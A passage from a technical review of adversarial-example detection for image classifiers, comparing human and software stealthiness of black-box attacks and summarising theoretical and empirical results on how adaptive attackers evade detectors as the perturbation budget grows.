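In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested the same attacks on software and on people. They compared the Square Attack with three other black-box attacks, which use only the target network's outputs. SimBA changes pixel values one at a time, and SimBA-DCT changes wave patterns, mostly at low frequencies. ECLIPSE, their own attack, blurs its estimate of the gradient before using it.

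The software detector learned to distinguish clean from attacked images by their frequency spectra. In a survey, 127 people rated how altered each image looked on a scale from 0 to 3. Panebianco and colleagues also counted the attacked images for which the classifier under attack lost less than 0.3 of its confidence in the attacker's chosen label after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

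| Attack | Software detection, AUC | People who saw no or slight alteration | Low loss after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 63% | 89% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 27% | 4% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 82% | 5% |
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 9% | 27% |

The Square Attack was the easiest to detect for both people and software, and SimBA was easier to detect than ECLIPSE for both. SimBA-DCT was the hardest for people to see but the second easiest for software to detect. A smooth pattern can be faint to the eye and still show up clearly in a spectrum. But four attacks are too few to establish a general relationship, and the software's AUCs for SimBA and SimBA-DCT varied by about 0.12 between test runs, so their order is uncertain. The software and compression tests also used a budget of 0.1, while the survey used 0.05.

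ECLIPSE gives more direct evidence that hiding an attack from software can make it easier for people to see. When Panebianco and colleagues removed the blurring step, the software's AUC rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.68. Yet more than half of the people who compared the two versions found the blurred one more visible. Smoother perturbations are therefore not always harder to see, despite the result for SimBA-DCT.

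At small budgets, software can detect perturbations much better than people can. Liu and colleagues' SPAM detector caught 94% of sign steps at 2/255 with about 5% false alarms, while participants in the bird survey did poorly at that budget. But the detector was trained on the same attack. Bonnet and colleagues' coordinated perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of 0.6/255, evaded a detector trained only on sign steps. Judging by the bird survey, people would probably miss them too.

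People can also respond to a perturbation without being aware of it. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment where participants saw two perturbed versions of a picture of a vase, one that a network labelled "cat" and one that it labelled "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but they picked the "cat" version reliably more often than chance. Asking people only whether an image looks altered would miss this influence.

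## When the attacker knows the detector

Most detection rates measured on photographs come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A larger ε usually makes these attacks easier to detect, because the sign step gets longer without changing direction. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and can choose any perturbation inside the L-infinity cube. The cube for ε = 8/255 contains the cube for ε = 4/255, so increasing ε gives this attacker new options without removing any. The share of images on which the best possible attacker can both change the label and escape detection therefore cannot fall as ε grows.

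### Shifts chosen after seeing the data

Smirnov works out what freedom of choice is worth when the clean input is Gaussian noise. The input has n independent values with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The attacker sees them and then has to move every value up or down by exactly a, so the perturbation is a corner of the cube, as a sign step is. The defender knows a but not the signs. For large n, and with a measured in units of σ, Smirnov proves two limits:

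- If a is below (π/√2)/√(ln n), the attacker can hide from every possible test.
- If a is above π/√(ln n), a test exists that almost always gives the right answer.

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, the limits are about 0.78 and 1.11. An attacker who chooses the signs blindly does much worse, because the energy test works once a is well above n^(−1/4), or about 0.13. With σ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, these three figures correspond to 20/255, 28/255 and 3.4/255.

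Smirnov's test divides the number line into bins of width a, with one bin centred on zero, and colours them alternately black and white. Any shift of ±a moves a value into a bin of the other colour. Clean Gaussian values fall slightly more often in the colour of the central bin, so an attack reverses the majority. The expected excess, as a share of all values, is approximately

G(a) ≈ (4/π) · exp(−π²/(2a²))

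This excess shrinks extremely fast as the bins get narrower. The defender can detect it only if it exceeds the random variation in the count, about 1/√n. Setting exp(−π²/(2a²)) equal to 1/√n gives the upper limit, π/√(ln n).

The lower limit comes from the same function. Smirnov shows that an attacker who may leave a share G(a) of the values unchanged, and moves the rest by ±a, can turn one Gaussian sample into another. If n·G(a) is far below 1, usually no value has to stay unchanged, so the attacker can meet the requirement to move every value. Setting exp(−π²/(2a²)) equal to 1/n gives a = (π/√2)/√(ln n).

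These limits are asymptotic, and 3,072 values are few enough for the difference to matter. Smirnov's proof also shows that, for finite n, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least (1 − G(a))ⁿ. At 0.78σ this bound is only 0.28, so it does not rule out a fairly good test. At 0.66σ it reaches 0.95, so no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect more than 10% of attacks. At the upper limit of 1.11σ, the coloured-bin test would still have false-alarm and miss rates of about 10% each.

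A shift of 8/255, or 0.31σ in this example, is far below all of these values. The energy test detects 98% of blind shifts of that size at a 5% false-alarm rate, but no test does better than guessing against Smirnov's attacker.

The attacker's advantage in this result comes from seeing the input before choosing the signs, and knowing the detector adds almost nothing. Smirnov notes that the attacker can ignore the test, and that the defender would not benefit from learning the attacker's strategy, because the attacked data have the same distribution as clean data.

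### How fragile the upper limit is

The upper limit depends on the rule that every value must move. Smirnov also considers an attacker who may leave some values unchanged, and finds that G(a) is then the critical share of unchanged values. At a shift of one standard deviation, G(a) is 0.9%, so with enough values, an attacker who may leave about 1% of them unchanged can shift the rest by that amount and stay hidden. At two standard deviations, G(a) is 37%. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker leave any number of values unchanged, so the coloured-bin test offers little protection against such an attacker.

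The shape of the noise also affects detection. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, replaces the coloured bins with a smooth wave, summing cos(πx/a) over all the values x. A shift of ±a reverses the sign of every term. In Gaussian noise with n = 3,072, this test has error rates of at most 10% when a is at least about 1.23σ. In Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same guarantee holds from 0.45σ, and the threshold falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), the same rate as for a blind shift.

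In Laplace noise with σ = 0.1, the wave test would catch about 92% of attacks at 8/255 with 5% false alarms, but in Gaussian noise of the same strength an attacker could hide completely. When a detector subtracts its prediction of each pixel from a photograph, the remainder usually looks more like Laplace noise than Gaussian noise. That should help the defender somewhat, but Huang's test also relies on the attacker moving every value by exactly *a* or an odd multiple of it.

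### When only the length is fixed

Smirnov illustrates the method with a simpler problem, in which the attacker must add a perturbation with an L2 norm of exactly R but may choose any direction. In this problem, the attacker can avoid detection until R approaches 2√n, again in units of σ.

In the proof, the clean input is a point X in n-dimensional space. The points at distance R from X that are as far from the origin as X form a sphere (a ring when n = 3), provided R is no more than twice the length of X. If the attacker moves to a random point on this sphere, the new point has the same length as X. Over many inputs, its direction is uniformly random and independent of its length, as it is for X. Those properties define this Gaussian distribution, so the attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution as clean ones.

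The length of X is almost always close to √n, so the argument holds until R is nearly 2√n. For larger R, the attacked input must be longer than a typical clean one, and checking its length reveals the attack. *Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) reaches the same threshold and describes the extreme case, where the attacker replaces X with −X. The perturbation, −2X, has four times the energy of the clean input, but the input's energy does not change.

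This is consistent with the energy test's formula. Its middle term, 2n·δ, averages zero only when the attacker chooses the perturbation δ without seeing the noise n. An attacker who sees the noise can make this term negative and cancel the energy that the perturbation adds.

For 3,072 values, an L2 norm of 2√n is about 111, which is a root-mean-square change of 2σ per value. An attacker restricted to the corners of the cube can avoid detection only up to an L2 norm of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 times √n, or about 37 to 61. Detectability therefore depends as much on which perturbations the attacker can use as on their energy.

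Mendelson and colleagues extend the hiding result to some other kinds of data whose values are independent, bounded and symmetric around zero. Photographs don't qualify because their pixels are not independent and their values are not symmetric, which is why people can recognise a photographic negative. Mendelson and colleagues also conjecture that if a test can detect perturbations of one size, some test can detect all larger ones, but they could not prove it for every set of permitted perturbations.

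### Why the sign step is still easy to detect

These theorems do not imply that the sign step is stealthy, even though it reaches the same corners as Smirnov's attacker. The gradient of the loss fixes every sign, so the attacker cannot adjust any of them to avoid detection. If those signs are nearly uncorrelated with the noise in the image, the middle term of the energy formula stays near zero and the step is about as detectable as a blind shift.

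Smirnov's attacker also has an easier task than a real attacker, because the altered input need not change any classifier's prediction. A real attacker has to use some of the freedom in choosing the perturbation to change the label, and the theorems do not show how much would remain for evading detection. Bonnet and colleagues' coordinated perturbations had more energy than the originals but were much harder for SRNet to detect, which suggests that considerable freedom can remain.

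### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, takes the label into account and makes no assumption about noise. He counts a classifier and its detector as robust on an image if together they label the clean image correctly without flagging it, and either flag or correctly label every altered version within distance ε. He proves that anyone with such a pair can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 without a detector.

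The classifier first runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier outputs the input's label. If not, it searches within distance ε/2 of the input for any other input that the detector accepts, and outputs that one's label.

The label is right if the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2. The search will then find an input that the detector accepts, because the clean image is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and so at most ε from the clean one. Within that distance the detector accepts only correctly labelled inputs. The argument works for any metric, including the L-infinity and L2 distances. For L2, halving the distance cuts the perturbation energy to a quarter.

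The search for a point that a neural network accepts may take far too long to run, because the region to be searched is high-dimensional. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative. Researchers do not know how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust, and evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data. A claim of strong detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of equally strong classification at ε/2.

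He applied this check to 14 published detectors. For many of them he added up the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy that each detector's results imply. The table compares some of these estimates with the best robust classifiers available to him.

| Dataset and norm | Detector's budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε, at least | Best classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
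|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Tramèr thinks these detectors are more likely to fail against a better attack than to represent a breakthrough in classification, mainly because most of them had been tested only against fixed attacks. Many published detectors have failed when other researchers tested them with attacks that took the detector into account.

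The last column of the table falls steadily as the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 grows, as it must when the attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget. The detectors' implied accuracy does not show this decline. A fixed attack with more energy leaves a stronger trace, so tests that use only fixed attacks can make a detector look good at the budgets where an adaptive attacker has the most perturbations to choose from.

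Detection is impossible in principle if the perturbation budget is large enough. One of the 14 detectors was claimed to withstand perturbations of MNIST digits with an L2 norm of up to 8.9. Tramèr points out that this is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace a 4 with a genuine 9, and a detector would have no way to tell, because the 9 is a clean image. An unclipped sign step at ε = 0.3 has a norm of 8.4, which is nearly as large, but it produces a noisy version of the original digit that a detector may well catch.

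Certified detectors, which have mathematical guarantees, fit the theorem closely. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier, which kept 39% accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, with a certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Allowing a system to flag inputs roughly doubled the budget it could withstand, a much smaller gain than fixed-attack tests suggest.

### Training a detector against its attacker

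Metzen and colleagues were among the first to test a detector against an attacker who also targets it. They attached a small detector network to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.3% accuracy on clean images, and trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They report the detector's accuracy on clean and attacked images together, so guessing would score 50%.

The detector did well against attackers who ignored it, at budgets where people see no difference. The L-infinity budgets ran from 1/255 to 4/255 and the L2 budgets from 0.08 to 0.31 on the 0 to 1 scale. A sign step of 1/255 has an L2 norm of 0.22, so the two ranges overlap. Larger budgets generally damaged the classifier more and made the attack easier to detect. The detector scored over 80% on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% on those that cut it below 10%. Attacks built for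 the L2 norm were slightly harder to detect than those built for L-infinity.

On ten classes of ImageNet, the detector scored at least 85% for every attack and budget except one. The detector learned nothing when trained on an iterative attack with an L2 budget of about 1.6, the smallest that Metzen and colleagues tried on these classes. But a detector trained on the same attack at three times that budget scored 78% on the weaker version. The weaker perturbations were therefore detectable, even though training on them directly had failed to produce a working detector.

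An attacker who targeted both the classifier and the detector needed a budget of only 1/255 to defeat the CIFAR-10 detector. The detector's score fell close to 50%, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector on attacks of this kind, generating new ones as the detector changed. The retrained detector scored above 70% however the attacker balanced the two goals.

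A score of 70% is modest for a working system. If the detector's scores on clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 28% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Metzen and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on the same type of attack it had trained on. They tried only one budget, so the experiment does not show how a larger ε would have changed the outcome.

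### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report similar results at a larger budget in *Learning to Verify*. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to judge its predictions. The system flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's chosen label too low a probability. They trained the verifier on attacks aimed at both networks. For comparison, they attacked four older types of detector in the same way, using each detector's own score.

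The table shows detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. SVHN contains small photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes. The last column compares the maximum energy under the L2 budget with the maximum under the L-infinity budget, assuming the networks received STL-10 images at their full 96 × 96 pixels.

| Dataset | Best older detector, 8/255 | Verifier, 8/255 | Verifier, L2 norm up to 3.0 | Energy limit, L2 ÷ L-infinity |
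|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% | 3.0 |
| SVHN | 2.4% | 41.7% | 2.4% | 3.0 |
| STL-10 | 0.2% | 46.9% | 62.0% | 0.33 |

The older detectors did worse than guessing. Their AUCs on CIFAR-10 were between 0.006 and 0.03, so they almost always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The verifier did better because it was trained against adaptive attacks. Without that training, its AUC in one CIFAR-10 experiment fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

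Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the verifier's robustness does not carry over reliably from one norm to another. Differences in the energy limits may also explain the uneven results. On the two datasets with small images, the L2 attacker could use three times as much energy as the L-infinity attacker, and the verifier caught almost nothing. On STL-10, the L2 attacker could use only a third as much, and the verifier did better than it did against the L-infinity attack at 8/255. This is the reverse of the pattern for plain sign steps. The evidence is weak, because the two attacks also use different methods and the verifier trained only on L-infinity attacks.

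Yun and colleagues count their system as successful if it either labels an attacked image correctly or flags it. They report that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, their layer-based detector alone succeeded on 21% to 23% of images under adaptive attack, and that adding a further component, called ATC, raised this to 93%. Tramèr's check gives some reason for caution about the 93%. If it held against every attack at 8/255, then after allowing for false alarms and ordinary errors, it would imply a classifier with about 81% accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% and needed adversarial training. Yun and colleagues also tried a second type of adaptive attack and an attack that uses no gradients, and they acknowledge that further adaptive strategies remain to be tested.

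Testing images in batches seems to make evading detection harder. Zhou and colleagues ran an attack at 4/255 that also tried to make their batch test's score look normal. Detection fell from 100% to 82% with batches of ten images, but was back at 99.8% with batches of 20. Of the test's two parts, the one that measures the spread of features weakened most. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 19% with ten images and recovered only to 61% with 50. These batches contained only attacked images, so the figures do not cover an attacker who also mixes in ordinary ones.

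### What a larger budget does

Few studies vary an adaptive attacker's perturbation budget. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) does so for a detector of malicious items in graphs, which are networks of linked items such as user accounts. The attacker knows the detector's weights and can change each feature of a malicious item by up to ε. On one dataset, the detector's AUC fell steadily from 0.90 at ε = 0.01 to 0.66 at ε = 0.5. On another, taken from Reddit, it was 0.42 at ε = 0.1 and 0.07 at ε = 0.5, so the detector usually rated malicious items as more normal than genuine ones.

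This is the clearest measurement of how a larger budget helps an attacker hide. The effect may be smaller for images, because an image attacker has to divide the budget between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Here the items were malicious from the start, so the attacker only had to evade the detector.

On ImageNet, as on MNIST, a detector that covers a larger budget raises more false alarms. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* caught at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet at every L2 budget up to 1.0. At a budget of 1.0, their false-alarm rate was just under 55%, and a rival method flagged every clean image at budgets of 0.6 and above. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a sign step of only 0.66/255 has an L2 norm of 1.0.
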